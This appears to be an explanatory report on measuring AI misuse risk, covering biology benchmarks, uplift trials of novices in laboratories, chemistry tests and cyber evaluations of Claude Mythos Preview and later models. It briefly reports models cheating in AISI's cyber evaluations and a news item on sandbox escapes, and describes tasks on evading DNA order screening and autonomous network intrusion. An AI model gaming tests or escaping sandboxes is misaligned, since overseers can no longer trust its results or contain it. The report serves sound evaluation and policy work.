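| Task | Experts' mean score, out of 1 | Models' mean scores, excluding refusals | Models that refused at least half the time |
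|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 of 8 |
| Getting past order screening | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.51 to 1.00 | None |

Liu and colleagues report that all the models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. On the screening task, however, only four of the eight models have usable scores, because three refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%. The weakest of the remaining four scored 0.39, beating seven of the 13 experts. The other six experts must therefore have scored at least 0.39, which accounts for most of the experts' average of 0.22, so the seven below them must have averaged close to zero. With the experts' scores so divided, outperforming the average expert means little.

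Programming explains part of the gap. Biologists normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, and several of the experts lost marks through coding errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have understated the experts' ability. For this reason, SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that the screening task may be the most relevant to biosecurity. That task has no published procedure to follow, and people were most competitive with the models on it. Models did worse on it than on the other two tasks, which suggests that they are better at applying established methods than at inventing new ones.

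That weakness may be shrinking. In June 2026, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a new record on SecureBio's screening task, though the approach it found would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. The version intended for release refused the task.

Liu and colleagues also ran the robot task in a real laboratory with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. A human assistant gave the model photographs of the robot, information about the materials and any error messages, and the model wrote and corrected the code. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than in simulation, where the model did not always check its own work. A computer-only test can therefore understate what a model achieves with feedback. But the assistant already had a working robot and a commercial kit with instructions, and an attacker would have to obtain the equivalent.

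### Specialised biological models

General-purpose models learn mostly from text, whereas specialised biological models learn from data such as protein and DNA sequences. Some of the biological models predict a protein's shape, and others propose proteins or genomes that do not exist in nature. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

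The best test of such a model is whether its designs work in a laboratory. In one experiment, researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. Later work found that viable designs of this kind stay close to known natural sequences. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has experimentally confirmed an AI design for a new human pathogen. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the US security non-profit NTI, describes recent progress as steady refinement. Large biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, and tools built for one purpose outperform them on specific tasks.

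Most of these tools are hard to use without training in both biology and computing. A general-purpose model can make up for missing training by choosing a tool, preparing its input and interpreting the output. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes two resulting dangers: less skilled people may gain access to existing capabilities, and skilled teams may be able to design more harmful things than before. Testing the general-purpose model and the specialised tool separately could miss both dangers.

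*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested whether seven models could choose and operate biological tools. Many scored around 80% when asked to choose a suitable tool for a given function. Scores fell when the question described a realistic research scenario, even among models that rarely refused. The models then had to operate two tools, one that makes predictions about viral proteins and one that designs proteins. They often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and many failures came from mishandled data.

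Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in their instructions to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail did not reliably improve the results. Expertise may therefore help less in directing these agents than one would expect, at least when the agents make mistakes in handling data rather than in biology.

SecureBio's newer results are stronger. When GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, its versions reached 82% of the originals' performance on average. An agent may therefore be able to recreate much of a tool from public information, which would weaken any policy that relies on restricting access to it. SecureBio's scientists found that the model still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

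Even a good design is only a computer file. Somebody has to turn it into physical material, usually through a supplier that may screen the order, and then test it. Many designs fail the test and have to be revised. Chan and colleagues treat designing a working protein, generating a genome, building a viable organism and producing a dangerous one as separate achievements. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the next, and a novel sequence is not necessarily harmful.

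### Chemistry

There has been less public testing in chemistry than in biology, although the early warning came from chemistry. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI model built for drug discovery could list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Models have since become more useful for practical work. Chan and colleagues describe two systems based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, that planned chemical reactions and carried them out with automated laboratory equipment. PhD-level experts scored 48% on the UK AI Security Institute's chemistry questions. Models have improved quickly on these questions and surpassed the experts, though by less than in biology. The Institute's experts scored 38% on chemistry troubleshooting, and every frontier model it tested in 2025 could outperform experts at troubleshooting. None of these tests measures whether someone could obtain controlled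 materials, make a substance safely or deliver it, which are the main practical obstacles in chemistry.

### The hands-on-skill objection

Sceptics can accept nearly all of these scores and still doubt that AI makes biological weapons much more likely, because they argue that the hard part is physical. Some laboratory skill comes only from practice, like riding a bicycle. Ho and Berg call this "somatic" tacit knowledge, and written tests do not measure it. Building a weapon would also require repeated real-world testing and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and difficult to assemble without attracting attention.

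Ho and Berg think the objection has merit but may be overstated. In their reading, expert virologists do not see physical skill as a clearly bigger obstacle than the others. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, such as what a contaminated sample looks like. The virology test was designed to capture that kind of knowledge. Many people also already have access to a suitably equipped laboratory through their work.

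SecureBio adds that troubleshooting help matters because it comes at the point where a beginner would otherwise give up. Tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take someone as far as the first serious failure, and the test covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to get stuck on without experienced guidance. Both points weaken the objection that a beginner would not know enough to ask a good question.

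A commentary in AI Frontiers by people who worked on the test goes much further. It argues that a few hundred people from top programmes once had these skills, that AI could give them to hundreds of millions, and that the chance of a deliberate release therefore rises "by orders of magnitude". That conclusion would follow only if expertise were the only obstacle to an attack. If an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practice, AI would add far fewer people who could succeed than there are people who can use a chatbot.

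The sceptics' case is strongest for a complete novice with no laboratory, and weakest for someone who has basic training and access to equipment but lacks specialist knowledge. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Trials that compare people working with and without AI can measure that gain directly, which benchmarks cannot do because they involve no human users.

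## Reading trials of people working with AI

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people with a task. Researchers give volunteers the same task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. In biology, such trials have found large gains on questions that people answer at a computer, and small or uncertain gains in the laboratory. Most of these trials have involved few people, and developers have since replaced the models used in them.

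### How an uplift trial works

Trials usually assign access to the AI at random. If people chose for themselves, those who used it might be keener or more skilled than those who did not, and researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the AI. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, especially in large groups.

Trials of misuse cannot recruit actual attackers. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift trials. They described using students, professionals or other experts instead. These people may have the same skills as an attacker, but they have different motives and will probably give up sooner. Most biology trials have recruited either novices or biologists with PhDs.

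The comparison group usually has the internet without AI, so researchers have to block the AI summaries that search engines now include. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. This baseline shows the total gain even when each model improves only slightly on the last.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a stand-in. They may ask for a written plan and have experts grade it, or set a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. A stand-in is useful only if it resembles the real thing, and it covers only one of the routes an attacker might take. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

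Researchers also have to define success, preferably before they see any results, so that they cannot pick whichever measure looks best. Completing the whole task is the easiest measure to interpret, but someone who failed at the last step scores the same as someone who never started. Graders should not know which participants had AI. Participants always know whether they have it, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.

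### Plans on paper, 2024 and 2025

The first well-known trials graded written plans. Mouton, Lucas and Guest recruited 36 people with different levels of expertise for RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Those with AI did not produce significantly better plans than those with only the internet. Users of one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only group, and users of another scored slightly higher. The participants had the public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the study measured what an ordinary user could get rather than the most the models could provide.

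OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, involving 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so both could plausibly be due to chance. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the model is so old, although the larger gain among experts is still suggestive.

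By 2025, Anthropic was running trials before releasing its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. In groups this small, one unusually good or bad participant can move the average considerably. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trials for the six other companies it assessed, including OpenAI, so it presumably did not count the 2024 study.

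### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

Someone with a good plan may still lack the skill to carry it out, so researchers at Los Alamos ran a small trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a human protein. All ten could use the internet, and half also had an OpenAI model. The results leaned in favour of the group with AI, but ten people were too few for a firm conclusion.

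The largest trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

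The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The main measure of success was completing all of the middle three, which formed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the list of available supplies included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

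The researchers blocked AI tools on the computers they gave to the internet group. Four people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together so that the assessors would not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against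 bias that random assignment provides, and testing several tasks makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance.

Hong and colleagues also tracked which of 22 steps each person reached. For 21 of those steps, the share who got that far was larger in the AI group. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress, even though hardly anyone in either group finished.

### What the trial could have missed

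The main result does not rule out that AI helped. The ratio of the two completion rates is (4/77) ÷ (5/76), or 0.79, so the AI group was about a fifth less likely to finish. But only nine people finished, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, as in the internet group, the interval means that the rate with AI could be as low as about 1.6% (0.24 × 6.6%) or as high as about 17% (2.62 × 6.6%). The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

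Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The internet group's odds were 5 to 71, a success rate of 6.6%. Doubling those odds gives 10 to 71, or 12.3%, and tripling them gives 17.4%. So if AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, the trial would have missed the increase almost two times in three.

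The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them about a 90% chance of finding a difference. The specialists and experienced forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected 12% and 27%. The tasks were too hard for nearly everyone, so there were too few successes to compare the two groups.

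Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. The result is a reasonable best estimate, but weaker evidence than one they had specified in advance.

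The trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase in novices' chances of completing the sequence with mid-2025 models, but it does little to show that those models gave no meaningful help. For a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, the upper end of the interval matters more than the estimate of 0.79.

### Results published since

Zhang and colleagues published a much more positive result in the same month. They tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one longer task, with or without AI. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the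 experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Their trial was less tightly controlled than the laboratory one. A few people found some of the questions online, and the researchers could not rule out that some people in the comparison condition used AI elsewhere. But the whole interval is well above 1, so these problems would have to be large to fully account for the result.

Two months later, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory procedure for a difficult but published virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would guarantee that the procedure did not work. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than the six with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the result fell well short of Anthropic's threshold for a notable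 result, an average below 1.8.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed expertise | Written plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Harmless laboratory task | Leaned upward, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory sequence over eight weeks | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |
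| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 18 biologists with PhDs | Written laboratory procedure | Significantly better, but none complete |

### Why the results differ

The kind of task explains much of the difference. On a computer-based question, a novice can sometimes submit the model's answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, the same person has to find the right supplies, handle them properly and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like.

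Poor laboratory skills were only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA assembly task, which requires some planning at a computer before the laboratory work. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly and that 12 of them, or 21%, succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41%. Models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage.

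The 41% figure may overstate the participants' ability, since people who planned well were perhaps better at laboratory work too. It still weakens the argument that hands-on skill is what protects the public. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives that view limited support. More novices than expected learned to grow cells, even without AI, but very few completed the whole sequence.

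*Experience* could increase or reduce uplift. A trained biologist has less to learn but may use the model better, and in OpenAI's 2024 study the experts gained more than the students. By contrast, specialists who examined Mythos Preview for Anthropic had the impression that it helps users most in the areas they know least about. One of them cautioned that people may fail to notice the model's mistakes outside their own field. Both laboratory trials recruited novices, so they can't show how experience affects uplift in bench work.

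Many participants also got less out of the models than they could have. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices they were assisting, so people were sometimes ignoring or spoiling good answers. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though models can use photographs to diagnose problems. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells. Using AI well probably depends more on skill than on time spent, and four hours of training may not be enough to teach that skill.

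Trials don't always show the improvement expected from newer models. In Anthropic's virology trials, people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to do the work instead of three, which could explain the reversal. It could also be due to chance, since each group had only ten people.

### Out of date on publication

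Laboratory trials take much longer than the gap between models. The 2025 laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up and run and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. The AI group received some of them as they appeared, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, so the treatment changed partway through. The laboratory work finished on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. By April, Anthropic was publishing results for Mythos Preview. Rodriguez and colleagues tested 2026 models and found that the models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back, and handled badly written prompts better.

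People's experience with AI changes too, and someone who had never used a chatbot in June 2025 may have had a year and a half of practice by now. The trial is therefore still good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but it cannot establish that current models give novices little help in the laboratory. Progress in models doesn't show that a new trial would find a large effect either, because novices would still have to carry out the better advice. The most lasting result may be the comparison group's 6.6%, because experts disagreed widely before the trial about what novices could do without AI, and later studies can compare their results with that figure.

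### Proposals for better trials

The METR post proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check whether quicker benchmarks are still a good guide. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. It also calls for trials with teams of experts, though such teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define. If a trial finds a problem after release, a company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model, but a trial six months after release would be too late for an open-weight model.

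Comparison groups will become harder to recruit as fewer people are willing to work without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests comparing people who use one model with people who use its successor. That would measure recent progress, but researchers would still need an older comparison without AI to estimate the total effect.

Other proposals deal with weaknesses in running and reporting trials. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want developers to keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study. They also suggest testing beforehand how well participants use AI, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people who broke the rules will admit it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks companies to publish scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. If the AI alone scores highest, the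 users are holding it back, and the measured uplift could rise as they improve. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

Researchers agree less about how much proof to demand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines and recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims in place of the usual 0.05. This would prevent many false alarms, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. The Los Alamos researchers argue that studies of dangerous capabilities cannot rely on traditional significance tests at all, and should combine numbers with close observation of what participants do. Their concern seems right for safety decisions, because missing a real danger can do far more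 harm than a false alarm, and a stricter threshold makes missing one more likely.

The guidelines' template for reporting a result is useful whichever threshold one prefers. It covers the people, the task, the AI, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. Under this template, the result of the 2025 laboratory trial would be that, among novices attempting a harmless laboratory sequence over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models multiplied the completion rate by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) compared with the internet alone. A claim about trained biologists, current models or an attacker who has to find a laboratory would need further evidence.

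## Judging the evidence on cyberattacks

AI models can find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits those weaknesses and carry an attack through a simulated company network. A model can improve greatly at one of these while barely improving at another. This matters for judging Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Critics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating. The public evidence strongly supports a jump in the ability to exploit flaws. The evidence for a jump in finding them is less clear, and there is little evidence of any kind about attacks on well-defended networks.

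### Finding, exploiting and intruding

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software, or in its setup, that lets people do things they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability. An *intrusion* is the whole operation, in which an attacker gets into a network, moves between computers and reaches something valuable, such as customer records.

Finding a flaw is most of what a defender needs, because an engineer can often fix it without knowing exactly how an attacker would have used it. An attacker needs more than the flaw itself, because many flaws only crash a program, and other protections can make even a serious flaw useless. But an intruder may not need a new flaw at all, since many organisations run software with old flaws they have never fixed.

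Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure exploitation. The table compares some of the main tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the last two.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Open-source software | At least a crash | Finding, then exploiting |
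| CyberGym | Descriptions of 1,507 past flaws | A crash that does not happen in the corrected software | Reproducing a known flaw |
| ExploitBench | Descriptions of 41 flaws in a browser component | Up to 16 levels of control, with standard protections on | Exploiting |
| ExploitGym | Descriptions of 898 flaws in widely used software | Running the attacker's own code, with standard protections off | Exploiting |
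| Capture-the-flag tasks | A small target system | Retrieving a hidden piece of text | Separate skills, including finding and exploiting |
| Cyber ranges | Access to a simulated network | Completing a long chain of steps | Intrusion |

When a test gives the model a description of the flaw, a high score is not evidence that the model could have found the flaw itself. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of whether models can find flaws in source code. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test comes closest, although it also rewards exploiting flaws. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, caused a crash 80% of the time on this test, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

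Scores also need adjusting when some tasks are impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws could be exploited to run an attacker's own code, so Epoch AI treated 65%, or about 584, as the maximum. A model that exploited 292 flaws would have a raw score of 32.5% but would have achieved 50% of the estimated maximum, and a raw score of 64% would be close to that maximum.

### Mythos Preview in the UK tests

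In a capture-the-flag task, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks usually require a person with more than ten years' experience. However, there are few of them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses a 70-task version of the set for historical comparisons, and only eight of those tasks are expert-level, so reliably solving one more would raise the expert-level score by 12.5 percentage points.

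These tasks test skills one at a time, but a real attacker has to combine them. AISI therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

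Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the attempt barely tested its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview.

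According to Epoch AI, the stronger version is the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April, and the weaker one is an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved during development. Some of the people who said Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were therefore right about the version they had in mind. Both versions go by the same name, so comparing published scores requires checking which one the testers used.

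### What ten attempts can show

The earlier version succeeded in three of its ten attempts and the later version in six. Ten attempts each are too few to conclude that the later version was twice as good.

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. At a true rate of 7%, it would succeed three or more times in only about 2.5% of such tests, and at 65%, it would succeed three times or fewer in only about 2.5%. The same calculation for six successes gives an interval of about 26% to 88%, so any true rate between 26% and 65% fits both results.

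Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the gap directly. If the two versions were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence that the model improved. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

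Other results make it more likely that the improvement is real. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, and Epoch AI judged it much stronger overall. But even a first completion may be partly due to luck, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%.

A model that completes a range can carry out the entire sequence, which matters because attackers can try more than once. At a success rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. At 7%, ten attempts would give about a 50% chance. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the owner and make the next one harder.

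The results also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI limited each range attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven earlier models on the same two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by a similar amount, with no plateau observed. A well-funded attacker might therefore get further with these models than the testers did.

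Models sometimes succeed in ways the testers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success rate is more convincing if the testers have read the records of how the model reached its goal.

### Networks with nobody defending them

AISI included no defensive software or security staff in the ranges, and it did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. On a company network, security software may block a suspicious program, and staff may disconnect a computer when they see an alert. The designers also placed the vulnerabilities in the network, so there was always a way through, and the model began with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

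AISI rightly limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems, which it found Mythos Preview could attack on its own once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Even so, the finding is worrying, because small water utilities and local governments often have weak defences.

The lack of defenders makes the ranges easier than a well-protected network, but the tests could also understate the danger because the model worked alone. A skilled human attacker could step in when the model got stuck, as the first version did in the office part of Cooling Tower, and then let it continue.

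AISI said in April 2026 that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but its ranges still lacked active defenders when it published its comparison of open-weight models that summer. Without active defenders, rising scores would increasingly show only that the best models can beat an undefended network.

### Were the model's abilities overstated?

The evidence on exploitation mostly favours Anthropic. Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into a single index and put the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. Many of the tests first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, but harder tests released later, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large difference.

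The argument about finding flaws is harder to settle. Epoch AI counted newly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. The true increase was probably larger, since some flaws take months to reach the public record.

Spending rose at the same time. Under Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations securing important software. A company that searches much harder will find more flaws even if its tools are no better. To separate capability from effort, researchers would have to give an old and a new model the same code and budget, then have people check the findings without knowing which model produced them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage on a fixed budget was unclear.

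The closest thing to such a comparison comes from the web browser Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. So large a difference on nearly the same software is hard to dismiss, but the counts do not show how much computing power and staff time went into each search, and Anthropic was promoting its own product. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it said the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

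#### The curl results

Sceptics often cite curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices. In May 2026, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it, and curl's maintainers rejected the model's four other claims. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and its developers had already used several AI scanners. The result is therefore good evidence that earlier tools could find many of the same flaws, but we can infer little from it about how the model would perform on ordinary, less thoroughly checked software.

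Mythos Preview found one flaw in curl, but more remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, which people discovered in a community effort after the model's finding. Four were medium severity, and one had been in the code for 25 years.

Curl joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic in the autumn, and on 5 November it received a report of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining one was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described.

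Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought the reports were high quality but far too often classed bugs as vulnerabilities. The service had found real problems in 41 of 45 cases, but the maintainers accepted only 11% of its security claims. They had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered that figure. Anthropic does not seem to have said which model the service uses, so the result cannot measure any particular model. For comparison, curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources between January and mid-November 2026.

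#### AISLE's small models

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, argued that much cheaper models could match the discoveries Anthropic had publicised. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE gave eight models the relevant code and some context. All eight, including a small model that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased. Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD.

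Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* also pointed out that the models often raised false alarms. They flagged the flawed FreeBSD code in all 18 trials, but they also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18.

False alarms matter a lot when real flaws are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 sections of a program contains a serious flaw. A model that flags every flawed section and two-thirds of the sound ones would raise about 667 alarms, only one of them genuine. This probably exaggerates the problem, because corrected code looks much like the flawed original, and the models might raise fewer alarms on ordinary code. But someone would have to check each alarm, so a cheap model can become expensive to use.

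AISLE's *System Over Model* answers part of this criticism. The company built a simple program that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. With small models, the program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This supports AISLE's view that a good surrounding system can make up for a weaker model, at least in finding flaws. The evidence for Mythos Preview is strongest on writing working exploits, which AISLE did not show the small models could do.

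The sceptics therefore have a good case that AI could find serious flaws before April 2026, and that extra spending produced some of the later surge. But they have not shown that Mythos Preview was mostly marketing. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. Writing a working exploit also confirms that a flaw is real. This saves defenders a lot of checking and would save attackers the same work.

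### Models released since

Developers have released several stronger models since April. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed AISI's 32-step simulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Mythos 5 across the company's own cyber tests. In November, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 was even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

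The most detailed recent results are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes tests it carried out in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model receives a goal and has to find its own way to reach it, sometimes by discovering a flaw that nobody has reported. This makes the suite more realistic than a test built around old vulnerabilities.

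| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
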